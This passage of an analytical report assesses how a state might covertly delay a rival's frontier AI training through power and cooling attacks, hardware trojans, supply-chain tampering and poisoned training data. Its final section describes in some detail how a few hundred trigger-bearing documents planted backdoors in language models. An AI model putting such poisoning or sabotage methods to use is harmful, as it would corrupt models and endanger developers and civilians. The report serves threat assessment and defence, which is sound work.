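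Other cooling failures have been similar in scale. In May 2026, overheating at an Amazon data centre in Virginia cut power to some machines and disrupted the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for more than five hours. ITPro's *The AWS outage explained* reports that Amazon took longer than it expected to bring extra cooling online. The problem lasted into the next day, according to Futurism's *In Irony-Soaked Incident, Amazon Data Center Shuts Down Due to High Temperatures*. In November 2026, the status tracker outages.live recorded a cooling fault at CoreWeave, which rents accelerators to AI developers. CoreWeave switched off some machines to reduce the heat.

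Restarting a site can take longer than repairing it. The internet company Cloudflare lost all power at the same data centre in Portland, Oregon, twice within five months. In its account of the second failure (2024), Cloudflare says the restart took about 72 hours the first time and about ten the second, after months of preparation.

An outage would delay a training run by its own length, plus the time needed to restart and to redo the work since the last checkpoint. An 11-hour outage with a ten-hour restart and hourly checkpoints would delay the run by about 21.5 hours. With a 72-hour restart, the delay would be about three and a half days. An attacker would need about 50 outages with the shorter restart, or 13 with the longer one, to match the 45-day delay that well-hidden corruption might cause. A large cluster might restart more slowly than these sites did, especially if the sudden loss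 of power or cooling broke some of its parts, but one outage would still usually delay the run by only days.

An attacker also couldn't pass off many outages as accidents. If a site normally has one serious cooling failure every ten years, and the failures are independent, the chance of three or more during a 90-day run is about one in 400,000. Real failures can cluster, as Cloudflare's did, because whatever caused the first one may still be there. Even so, a third failure would bring in investigators who would consider sabotage as well as human error.

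### Could an attack close a site for months?

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the American consultancy Gladstone AI, claims that relatively cheap attacks could disable a leading AI data centre for months. If that is right, power and cooling are far more attractive targets than the accidents suggest.

How long recovery takes depends on whether the attack breaks anything. Engineers can switch equipment back on if the attack only turned it off, but if it destroyed a large transformer, the site may have to wait for a new one. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, reported in 2024 that large transformers took 80 to 210 weeks to arrive.

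Physical damage can greatly prolong an outage. In September 2025, backup batteries caught fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, and about 700 systems went offline. Restoring them all took more than a month. The fire was an accident, and it destroyed computers as well as batteries.

So a months-long closure is possible, but it is much harder to judge whether an attacker could cause one cheaply, or without a physical attack. Gladstone withholds the details for security reasons and relies heavily on interviews with people it doesn't name. TIME's coverage of the report mentions an attempted attack on one component of an AI data centre that would have closed the site for months if it had worked, but names neither the site nor the component. Withholding these details may be sensible, but it means outsiders can't check the claim. No cyberattack is publicly known to have closed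 a large data centre for months by damaging its power or cooling.

Large sites also have many transformers, chillers and generators, and losing some of them needn't close the site. If an attack removed a share *s* of the site's usable power for the rest of a run:

delay = days of work remaining × *s* / (1 − *s*)

Losing a fifth of the power at the start of a 90-day run would delay its completion by about 22 days. Operators would shorten the delay by renting equipment, using spares or taking power from less important work. To shut down the whole site, the attacker would have to damage something that every part of it needed or hit many machines at once, which would look less like an accident.

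The developer might also move the run to another site. Rainier has about 7% of the computing power capacity at the 99 sites that Epoch covers, though most of the rest belongs to other companies or is already in use. A laboratory that strictly limits outgoing data would probably have to carry the checkpoint there on physical storage, under guard.

Gladstone's claim is best treated as a possible worst case. Public evidence suggests that an attack would delay training by days if it leaves equipment intact, and perhaps by weeks or months if it breaks equipment the site can't replace or work around.

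### Who got the blame for past attacks

Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, a summary of Clancy and Naugle's paper, says that attacks on power and cooling controls leave less evidence of who acted than a physical strike does. Their model is qualitative and doesn't test this. Three attacks on energy systems give some idea of how long such an attacker might stay unnamed.

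| Attack | What it affected | Loss of service | First official accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Three regional electricity companies, about 225,000 customers | One to six hours | Within a week |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv's electricity demand | A little over an hour | Within about two months |
| Poland, December 2025 | More than 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant | No power cuts or loss of heating | Within three weeks |

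In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, operators watched somebody else move the cursors on their screens, so they knew what was happening while the power was still going out. Staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand, but the companies ran with damaged control systems for months. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia almost immediately. In October 2020, almost five years later, the US Department of Justice charged six Russian military intelligence officers with this and other attacks.

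The same charges covered the 2016 attack, which was shorter and more automated. The security company Dragos later argued that the attackers had also tried to set equipment up to break when engineers restored the power. If so, they failed. Lasting damage may be much harder to cause than a blackout, even for a capable state with long access to a grid.

The Polish attack came on 29 December 2025. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, reported that the wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating. The attackers damaged some of the farms' control equipment beyond repair. They also tried to wipe the computers at the heat and power plant, which serves almost half a million people, but the plant kept running.

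By mid-January, Prime Minister Donald Tusk had said the evidence pointed to groups linked to the Russian services. Specialists still disagreed about which group was responsible. The security company ESET suspected one belonging to Russian military intelligence, while CERT Polska linked the attack to one that other governments associate with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The disagreement hardly helps Russia, because a government deciding how to respond mainly needs to know which country was responsible.

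These cases suggest that a state would struggle to remain unknown, since governments named a country within days or weeks, long before anyone brought charges. But the attackers probably weren't trying very hard to hide that an attack had happened, and Russia was an obvious suspect because it was already in conflict with Ukraine and hostile to Poland. The table would also omit any attack that everyone mistook for an accident, such as a faulty valve or a contractor's carelessness.

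### Volt Typhoon and access prepared in advance

China may already have some of the access it would need to attack the American power supply. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the NSA, the FBI and their allies published a warning about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that they attribute to the Chinese state. The group had broken into the office networks of energy, water, transport and communications organisations, and in some cases had kept its access for at least five years.

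The agencies judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to move from office networks to the systems that control physical equipment, so that it could disrupt those systems in a crisis or war. They based this partly on its choice of targets, many of which offered little worth spying on. China denies involvement. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had made indirect remarks at a private meeting with American officials in December 2024 that seemed to acknowledge the intrusions and link them to US support for Taiwan.

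A group with access to a utility's office network can't necessarily cut the power, and the agencies reported no blackout. They also described a plan to use such access in a major conflict. Using it to delay one training run would alert defenders across the country, and China could quickly lose access that had taken years to build. It might accept that loss to stop a rival about to make a decisive advance in AI, but probably not to cause a delay of a few days.

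The warning also weakens China's deniability. If a power failure stopped an American training run and investigators found signs of an intruder, they would suspect Volt Typhoon first. Another state could try to exploit that suspicion by imitating the group.

Besides Volt Typhoon, American prosecutors have linked a group called QTFY to the Chinese state, and court records list power companies among its targets, according to a 2026 opinion column from Blaze Media. The column adds that the public evidence doesn't show that QTFY got into every network on the list.

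### Hidden functions in foreign equipment

If a manufacturer built a device to obey remote commands, an attacker wouldn't need to break into it. On 26 August 2026, President Trump declared an emergency over this danger. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) bans new purchases, imports and installations of foreign-made grid equipment if the energy secretary finds that a supplier has ties to certain foreign governments and that the equipment poses an undue risk. After considering the effect on reliability, the secretary may also require utilities to isolate or replace equipment they already have.

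The order names no country. Martin (2026), in *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, interprets it as applying to suppliers with ties to any of 24 countries, of which only China sells a wide range of the equipment covered. The order covers transformers, turbines, inverters (devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid), backup generators and the battery systems that support critical infrastructure. It does not cover local distribution equipment. The inclusion of backup equipment matters for a training site because a weakness shared by its main and backup equipment would defeat the purpose of having a backup.

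The order contains little evidence of tampering. It says that foreign equipment "might have digital backdoors" but cites no example. In the best-known public report, recalled in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump declares national emergency over foreign power equipment*, Reuters wrote in 2025 that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters. Such devices could give someone remote access, but manufacturers also fit communication parts for maintenance and sometimes document them badly. The report did not show that anyone had used the devices for sabotage.

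In an earlier case, in 2019, American officials diverted a large Chinese-made transformer to Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, for examination. Again, no public finding of a backdoor followed. The examiners may have found nothing, or the government may have kept the results secret, so the lack of a public finding is weak evidence either way.

There is a stronger case for precaution than for the claim that anyone has found a backdoor in foreign energy equipment. Mint's *Trump Signs Order to Ban Some Foreign Energy Equipment From Grid* gives figures showing that China has about 80% of the world's manufacturing capacity for batteries and solar inverters. Operators can now control much of this equipment remotely. NDTV Profit's *Trump Declares National Emergency, Bans Use Of Foreign Equipment* reports that the European Commission has also barred Chinese inverters from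 energy projects that receive public money. But Trump's order would benefit American manufacturers, and in it he also asks officials to favour them in federal purchases, so security is probably not its only purpose.

The order will not remove the risk soon either. *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid* (Walton, 2026) reports that the Energy Department has 120 days, until 24 December 2026, to publish the rules, and that manufacturers warn the origin of software can be hard to establish. Replacing installed equipment would take much longer. The order might also lead foreign suppliers to stop deliveries, which could delay repairs after an attack even if their equipment contained no backdoor.

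A state would be unwise to use a hidden function in widely sold equipment to delay one laboratory. Once investigators found the function, they could check for it in every similar device, and other countries would stop buying from the supplier. Investigators would also suspect the country that made the equipment, although another state could have discovered and used the function.

### The cost to civilians

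Attacks on the grid can harm people who have nothing to do with AI. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that the August 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. An attack that cut heating in winter could also kill people. A state would take these risks to gain perhaps a few days, and many governments would refuse on moral grounds alone.

There is a practical reason to reject it too. The expected cost of retaliation to the attacker is roughly:

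expected cost = P(author named) × cost of the response

Harm to civilians tends to raise both the chance of exposure and the severity of the response. The victim's government would assign more investigators, its allies would be readier to share intelligence, and the public would demand an answer. If a regional blackout doubled each, the attacker's expected punishment would be four times as high. Ukraine and Poland did not use force against Russia solely over attacks on their civilian energy systems, but the United States might respond differently to an attack at home, especially one that killed people.

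An attacker could reduce the harm to outsiders by interfering only with the site's own cooling or generators. The CME and Amazon failures disrupted many other businesses, but few outsiders depend on a building that houses only a training cluster. A failure inside the site could also pass for a local accident, at least once. If investigators found tampering, though, the target would reveal the motive. Only a few states would gain from stopping one laboratory's training run, whereas a regional blackout could be the work of many different enemies.

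## Could accelerators be tampered with before they reach the cluster?

A cluster's owner uses machines made by other companies, so a state with access to one of those companies may be able to tamper with the cluster without breaking into it. The state could hide a hardware trojan (a malicious change to a chip or circuit board) in a machine, or alter the machine's firmware (the software that starts it up and controls its basic functions).

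### How an accelerator reaches a cluster

Nvidia, the American company that designs the most widely used accelerators, outsources the manufacturing. Its engineers write a description of the chip, which software turns into a plan of logic gates, the tiny circuits that each perform one step of a calculation. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip, and a packaging plant joins it to its memory. According to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, the memory comes from SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and the Taiwanese companies Foxconn and Quanta assemble the servers. Carriers deliver the servers, and technicians install them and replace broken parts for as long as the cluster runs.

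Hundreds of firms could tamper with some part of an accelerator system before it reaches the cluster, but only a handful could alter the accelerator chip itself. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet with 72 of its newest accelerators, has 1.3 million components, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS. Nvidia counts more than 350 factories in 30 countries that help build these systems. But many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

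| Stage | Where most of it happens | States with the easiest access |
|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | United States |
| Fabrication and packaging | Taiwan, with some now in Arizona | Taiwan, United States |
| Memory | South Korea | South Korea |
| Bare circuit boards and optical modules | China | China |
| Board and server assembly | Taiwan, Mexico | Taiwan, Mexico |
| Firmware | Offices of the chip, server and component makers | Each maker's home state |
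| Shipping | Ports, airports and warehouses | States along the route |
| Maintenance | The data centre | The host state, and any state with an agent among the technicians |

Access here means legal power over a company or a good chance of placing an agent inside it. It doesn't mean the company would cooperate.

### What the United States and China can each reach

The United States has the most valuable position, because American companies design the leading accelerators and write much of the software that runs on them. But it relies on partners for most of the manufacturing. Only about 12% of the world's chip-making capacity is in the United States, according to *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. Nvidia reports that TSMC now makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin, in Phoenix. But in mid-2025, factories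 in Taiwan made over 90% of the boards and modules that carry the chips, according to Evertiq's *Trump's first onshoring win isn’t the iPhone* (2025).

Final server assembly has been moving closer to the American market. Mexico supplied nearly 40% of US server imports in the second quarter of 2026, more than Taiwan did, according to *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* (Mexico News Daily). But the companies that run the assembly are still mainly Taiwanese, and S&P Global (2026) found that Mexico's imports from Taiwan rose by 146% in the year to June.

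China has lost most of its assembly of finished AI servers for American buyers, according to *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the Coalition for Prosperous America, a lobby group for domestic manufacturers. But Chinese firms still supply components, including about two-thirds of the world's data-centre optical transceivers, the modules that turn electrical signals into light and back so that servers can exchange data, according to Counterpoint Research's *Hidden China risks are emerging in America’s multibillion-dollar AI data center boom* (2026). A Counterpoint analyst thinks Western rivals could not replace the two largest Chinese suppliers within one to two years. InnoLight, one of the two, sells to companies building the largest AI clusters, including Nvidia, Google and Amazon, according to *From optical modules to chips* (2026), which The Star reprinted from China's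 state news agency.

*U.S. PCB dependence on China raises AI and defense supply risks*, an article on the financial website Traders Union, reports that nearly all AI circuit boards for Nvidia and other chip companies come from China. This probably refers to bare boards, the plates of printed wiring onto which Taiwanese factories later mount the chips, so it probably doesn't contradict the 90% figure for Taiwan. According to a supplier's listing document on the Hong Kong stock exchange, circuit boards and optical parts together make up about 9% to 14% of the cost of an AI server's parts.

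Optical modules are cheap, but a faulty one can still stop a training run. Because the modules only carry data, and network equipment normally checks arriving data for damage, tampering with them would mostly cause slow or broken links, which operators already deal with every day. China's position in the supply chain is therefore better suited to interrupting an American training run than to corrupting its results.

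The United States is in principle better placed to tamper with a Chinese laboratory's accelerators, since many Chinese models have been trained on Nvidia chips, but its own export controls are eroding that advantage. By December 2026 Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China and had stopped selling the H200, the best chip it was allowed to ship there, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. American agencies therefore have fewer China-bound chips to tamper with. Smuggled chips still reach China, but middlemen decide who gets them, and American chip designers have no access to the accelerators of a laboratory that switches to the Chinese company Huawei.

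### Tracking, disabling and spoiling

A tracker reports a machine's location without affecting its calculations, so it doesn't delay training. A remote shutdown stops the machine on command, but the operators would notice immediately, and nobody would mistake the simultaneous failure of thousands of accelerators for an accident. Only sabotage that makes results wrong could disrupt training and stay hidden for weeks, but it is by far the hardest to build.

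A shutdown could still be very effective against a developer that can't buy replacements. By the formula used earlier for lost power, a developer that lost 70% of its accelerators at the start of a 90-day run would finish about 210 days late. But its government would know whom to suspect, because few organisations besides the manufacturer could build such a function into every chip. A state might consider a shutdown in an open crisis, when it no longer needs to deny involvement.

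The survey *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists model corruption and backdoors among the harms that a trojan in an accelerator could cause. No such trojan in a commercial accelerator is publicly known. A typical trojan has a small trigger circuit, which detects a rare condition, and a payload, which does the damage. If the payload were always active, the chip would probably fail the manufacturer's tests. A rare trigger can let the chip pass, but the attacker must then predict, long before the chip goes on sale, a condition that will occur in the rival's training run and almost nowhere else.

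Firmware is easier to change than silicon, and an attacker can change it even after delivery, through an update. It is also easier to check. Many devices refuse firmware that lacks the manufacturer's digital signature, and an owner can compare the installed copy with the manufacturer's original. These checks catch tampering in transit or in a warehouse, but not tampering at the manufacturer, because the altered firmware would carry a genuine signature.

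### What inspectors can find

Researchers have tested two ways of finding hardware trojans: examining finished chips under a microscope, and searching the design before a factory makes it.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the best-known microscope test, by a German and Belgian team. The researchers had four real chips and the plans for them. Because they couldn't alter chips that already existed, one of them secretly altered the plans, and the others looked for places where chip and plan disagreed. They photographed the lowest layers with an electron microscope and used software to compare the images with the plans cell by cell (a cell is a standard building block of a few transistors). They found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the chip with the finest structures, at 28 nanometres. The software also flagged 500 untouched cells out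 of more than 1.5 million, or about one in 3,000.

The team hoped that sharper images would fix the misses. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the same images to see whether that was likely. They located the tiny vertical connections in each type of cell, averaging over up to 50 copies to remove dust and noise. They then compared every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions, and scored each pair by the share of connections that matched. Five pairs matched perfectly on the 28-nanometre chip, one each on the 40- and 90-nanometre chips, and none on the 65-nanometre chip.

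Better image quality alone would not distinguish the cells in these pairs, because they look the same from that side. The researchers' new method caught every change in the original test, which suggests that the 40 changes were easier to detect than those a well-informed attacker would make. The researchers expect that more elaborate microscopy could tell some of the matching cells apart, at a high cost, and they did not examine whether electrical tests would. As a simple defence, they suggest that designers of sensitive chips avoid cells that look identical to another cell.

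Microscopy of this kind destroys the chip, so inspectors can only take samples. If somebody altered the plans that the factory used, every chip has the change and one sample could reveal it. But if somebody altered one server in a thousand, a random sample of 300 servers has only a 26% chance of including an altered one. Destroying one accelerator from each of those 300 servers would cost $9 million, at an illustrative price of $30,000 per accelerator.

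Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, searched designs for trojans instead. Their software translates the plan of gates into a uniform network, learns which patterns of connection are common, and ranks the gates from most to least unusual. It needs no clean copy for comparison. They planted trojans in 14 basic designs, and a randomly chosen trojan gate ranked as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary gate about 84% of the time (their conclusion gives 81%).

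The largest design tested had 9.87 million gates, of which 171 belonged to trojans. An analyst who checked the most suspicious tenth would find about 154 of the 171, but would have to look at 987,000 gates. Confirming one trojan gate is enough, though, to show that the design was tampered with. In the smaller designs, the most suspicious tenth contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of the trojan gates. The method checks only the design, so it can't find changes made at the factory.

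Popryho and colleagues believe this is the first such test on designs with millions of gates. Nvidia's Rubin chip has 336 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). At about six transistors per simple gate, the largest test design would have about 60 million, so Rubin is more than 5,000 times as big. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because much of an accelerator is memory or many copies of the same circuit. The software's running time grows slightly faster than the size of the design, so computers could perhaps manage a chip as big as Rubin, but people could not inspect a tenth of it by hand.

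The microscope results are also far from current practice. TSMC now makes accelerators with processes it calls 3 or 4 nanometres, which are far finer than 28 nanometres. At one false alarm per 3,000 cells, a chip with ten billion cells would produce over three million false alarms. These studies therefore give little assurance that a finished accelerator is free of trojans, though they also don't show that anyone has hidden one there.

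Developers can also test the hardware without opening it by comparing its results with those of other machines, as they do to find accidental faults. To guard against deception like that of fast16, they would need to compare chips of different makes. Anthropic, which uses accelerators designed by Google, Amazon and Nvidia, could do this more easily than a developer that depends on a single supplier.

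### What states are known to have done

The best-documented case of a state tampering with computer equipment on its way to a customer involves the NSA. Edward Snowden leaked an internal document from June 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in *No Place to Hide* (2014). The document describes how staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed surveillance devices, repacked the goods and sent them on. The agency considered these operations among its most productive. Their purpose was espionage, but a team with the same access could also install devices for sabotage.

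A state has also sabotaged a supply chain with lethal results. In September 2024, thousands of pagers in which Israel had hidden explosives blew up in Lebanon and Syria, killing members of the armed group Hezbollah and several bystanders, including children. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged the operation two months later. Former Israeli agents told the American programme *60 Minutes* that they had begun a related operation with walkie-talkies ten years earlier. The case shows that an intelligence service can run a false supplier for years. It is less informative about corrupting a computation, because the pagers had to work only once and the attack didn't need to look like a fault.

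There is also fairly good evidence that American officials have hidden trackers in shipments of AI servers. Reuters reported this in August 2025, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge. The officials chose shipments that seemed likely to end up in China illegally, and put trackers in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. A court filing in a smuggling case showed one suspect warning another to look for trackers. Nobody has suggested that these trackers affected the chips' calculations.

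The most famous accusation has much weaker support. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek, citing 17 unnamed sources, reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the story in unusual detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. An outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware on the boards it tested. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board. After so many years, and with so many boards supposedly in circulation, this is strong evidence against the original story, though perhaps not against a smaller incident behind it.

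On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese market, but presented no technical evidence. It pointed to proposals in the US Congress for tracking exported chips and claimed that American experts regarded Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches, and argued that adding one would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. That is a good argument against a shutdown function, though Nvidia has a commercial interest in making it. China also had a motive for complaining, because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

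### Will American chips have to report their location?

The proposals that worried the Chinese regulator are now close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, but accounts of that version differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a press release from the House's committee on China, reports that it called for mechanisms to verify where chips are. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it did not force companies to build in tracking or remote shutdown and instead accepted some of their existing security practices.

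The Senate then put the bill into its version of the annual defence act. In November the Trump administration had still not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported in December that the leading lawmakers of both chambers had agreed to keep it in the final text, which Congress still had to pass. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or to monitor stocks of them, to prevent their diversion to countries such as China. Eastland does not mention remote shutdown.

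An industry group that includes Nvidia had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But in the same week, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its accelerators would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show American auditors where the chips are.

A location check can't spoil a training run, but it gives the chip a regular channel to the outside, which an attacker might try to misuse. It also gives foreign buyers a reason to wonder what else the chip might do. American officials may accept these drawbacks, since keeping accelerators out of China altogether would slow a Chinese laboratory more reliably than tampering with them.

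### Tampering in shared data centres

An attacker can also tamper with hardware after it is installed. Many data centres offer colocation, where several companies rent server space in the same building. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, estimate that colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. They warn that an American developer could be training its models one rack away from a Chinese tenant. Short-term contractors constantly replace servers, and a technician or tenant who visits regularly might get past the keycards and cameras to plant a device or swap a part.

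Shah and Feldman focus mostly on theft, and they name no case in which this has happened. Their figures also show that most computing capacity is not in shared buildings. The largest training sites, such as Amazon's for Anthropic in Indiana, serve a single developer. The danger is greater for smaller projects and for clusters in Southeast Asia, where American and Chinese companies compete for the same scarce space. A laboratory that runs its experiments there could lose time as ByteDance's Goku team did.

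Paganini (2023) reports in *Resecurity warns about cyber-attacks on data center service providers* that the security company Resecurity warned several data center operators in September 2021 about malicious activity aimed at them and their customers. The attacks were intrusions into computer systems, and nobody reported altered hardware.

American rules currently do little about shared sites. A January 2025 rule would have required companies to keep model weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but Shah and Feldman consider it effectively dead. The Commerce Department also drafted a restriction on selling Chinese equipment to American data centres. The Trump administration shelved it early in 2026 to avoid provoking Beijing.

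### Why the attacker may hit the wrong machines

An attacker who wants to change a chip's design has to start years before the chip reaches a customer, when nobody can know which laboratory will be leading or which chips it will use for its most important run. Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, so the attacker also has to start again every year or the tampering will become obsolete.

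The altered parts then go to all of the supplier's customers. If an attacker alters 10,000 parts at a factory and the target buys a tenth of the factory's output, about 1,000 reach the target and 9,000 go to other companies, some of them perhaps in the attacker's own country. If each part independently has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of being seen by an engineer who recognises the change, there is about a 63% chance that somebody will find one within a year. As with a hidden function in grid equipment, one discovery would expose the whole batch, and delivery records would lead investigators back to the factory. If InnoLight were the supplier, it would risk losing its American business, which is surely worth more to China than a few weeks' delay at one laboratory.

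Intercepting a shipment addressed to the target avoids sending altered accelerators to the wrong customer, and altering fewer of them makes discovery less likely. But a few bad accelerators in a huge cluster have very little effect, because the cluster averages their results with those of all the healthy ones. Weakening the model therefore requires altering many machines, which makes discovery more likely.

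### What it costs to distrust the hardware

Successful tampering would give an attacker longer-lasting access than a stolen password would. A hardware trojan would remain even if the developer reinstalled its software and dismissed its staff, and no update can repair altered silicon. The same chips could disrupt several training runs, at least until the developer buys the next generation.

Tampering would still do damage after it was discovered. If engineers found one altered board in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the developer wouldn't throw them all away, because at $30,000 each they cost $3 billion. It would sort them by supplier and delivery date and set the suspect batch aside. If that batch were a fifth of the cluster, the run would finish about three weeks late, the same delay as if the site had lost a fifth of its power. If the whole cluster were suspect, the developer could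 keep using it and check the results by repeating a sample of the training steps on another make of chip. This check takes little computation, but it protects only against wrong results. A developer that also feared theft or a planted backdoor might have to stop until it had examined the machines.

A developer that has to switch suppliers loses much more time. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, which the Chinese authorities had encouraged it to use. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for the training. The change of hardware alone delayed the model by months, with no reported sabotage.

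Suspicion of tampering can do harm even if nobody has altered anything. Supermicro's shares lost about 40% of their value on the day of Bloomberg's story. In the weeks after the Chinese regulator questioned Nvidia, officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and those companies went without chips they had wanted. A state might therefore slow a rival by planting a convincing rumour, which would be far cheaper and less risky than tampering with hardware at a factory. Such a rumour would be less likely to alarm a developer that regularly compares its machines with another manufacturer's.

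## Could poisoned training data weaken a frontier model?

Data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in the data from which a model learns, is probably the easiest form of covert disruption to attempt. A state may only have to publish text on the web and wait for the developer's software to collect it, whereas tampering with the developer's accelerators requires somebody in a factory, a warehouse or the data centre. Although 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, making a frontier model worse in general would probably take many millions.

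### How an outsider could reach the data

Developers collect much of their pre-training data with crawlers, programs that copy public web pages, and get some through agreements with websites. The Polish business news site Forsal.pl reports in *Czy można zmanipulować sztuczną inteligencję?* that Google made an agreement with the discussion site Reddit in February 2024 to train on its users' posts, and that OpenAI made a similar one. Anyone with a Reddit account can write something that might end up in a training run, but they can't tell whether it will get through the developer's filters or change the model if it does. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray".

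Developers also buy data and pay contractors to write sample answers and rate the model's answers. To poison this data, an outsider would have to break into the supplier or get a job there. These datasets are smaller than web data, so the same amount of poison would make up a larger share. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that developers check post-training data less strictly than web data.

The developer holds the rest of the training data, including the filtered collections and the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Only an intruder or an insider could change these, and that person could also read the filters and write examples that pass them. User feedback is a partial exception because it comes from the public, though the developer stores it.

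| Data | What an outsider needs | Control over which developer receives the poison | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web | A website or an account | Very little | Filters and removal of duplicates |
| Purchased or contracted | Access to the supplier | Good, if the supplier serves few developers | Reviews, and records of who wrote what |
| Held by the developer | Access to the developer's systems | Complete | Access controls and protected copies |

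### What 250 documents did

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published experiment on poisoned pre-training data, a collaboration between the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using compute efficiently, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of clean text. With three repeats of every combination, they trained 72 models.

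Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise. They chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pre-training, without first training the model to follow instructions.

To measure it, they gave each model 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote:

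perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token it produced. A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Random text has a higher perplexity than fluent text, and an increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the writing was visibly damaged.

With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at all four model sizes by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

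Smaller tests gave similar results for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues took an existing, half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, though training on clean text afterwards gradually weakened the backdoor. They also fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples they needed.

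The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. One earlier team found that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish did survive, in models of up to 7 billion weights. Another found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but that team planted them after pre-training.

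### Why the result doesn't establish cheap sabotage

Souly and colleagues' models wrote normally without the trigger, so the experiment says little about a general loss of ability.

Some commentary goes further than the experiment did. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* mentions the trigger, but then says that this small amount of corrupted data can disrupt models regardless of their size. Banerjee and Aarne also extend the finding to models "of any size", although the largest model tested was far smaller than a frontier model. Anthropic's own summary is more careful, saying it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

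A backdoor may take so few documents because its trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary text. The poisoned documents were therefore almost the only ones that taught the model what to write after the trigger. Documents that teach bad grammar or false arithmetic, by contrast, are vastly outnumbered by correct ones.

A rough calculation shows the difference in scale. Suppose that poisoned text does no harm beyond wasting the time the cluster spends on it:

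delay = share of poisoned tokens × length of the run

If poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the data, a 90-day run would lose under 13 seconds to them. To waste one day, the attacker would have to supply 1/90 of the data. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Llama 3 was trained on, that is roughly 167 billion tokens, or 100 million documents as long as those in the experiment.

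### How much bad data harms a model?

The calculation may understate the harm to the developer, because bad data can damage a model's knowledge as well as waste time. AIhub, a website about AI research, describes a study in which researchers replaced just 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat harmful errors, but they did as well as clean models on standard medical tests.

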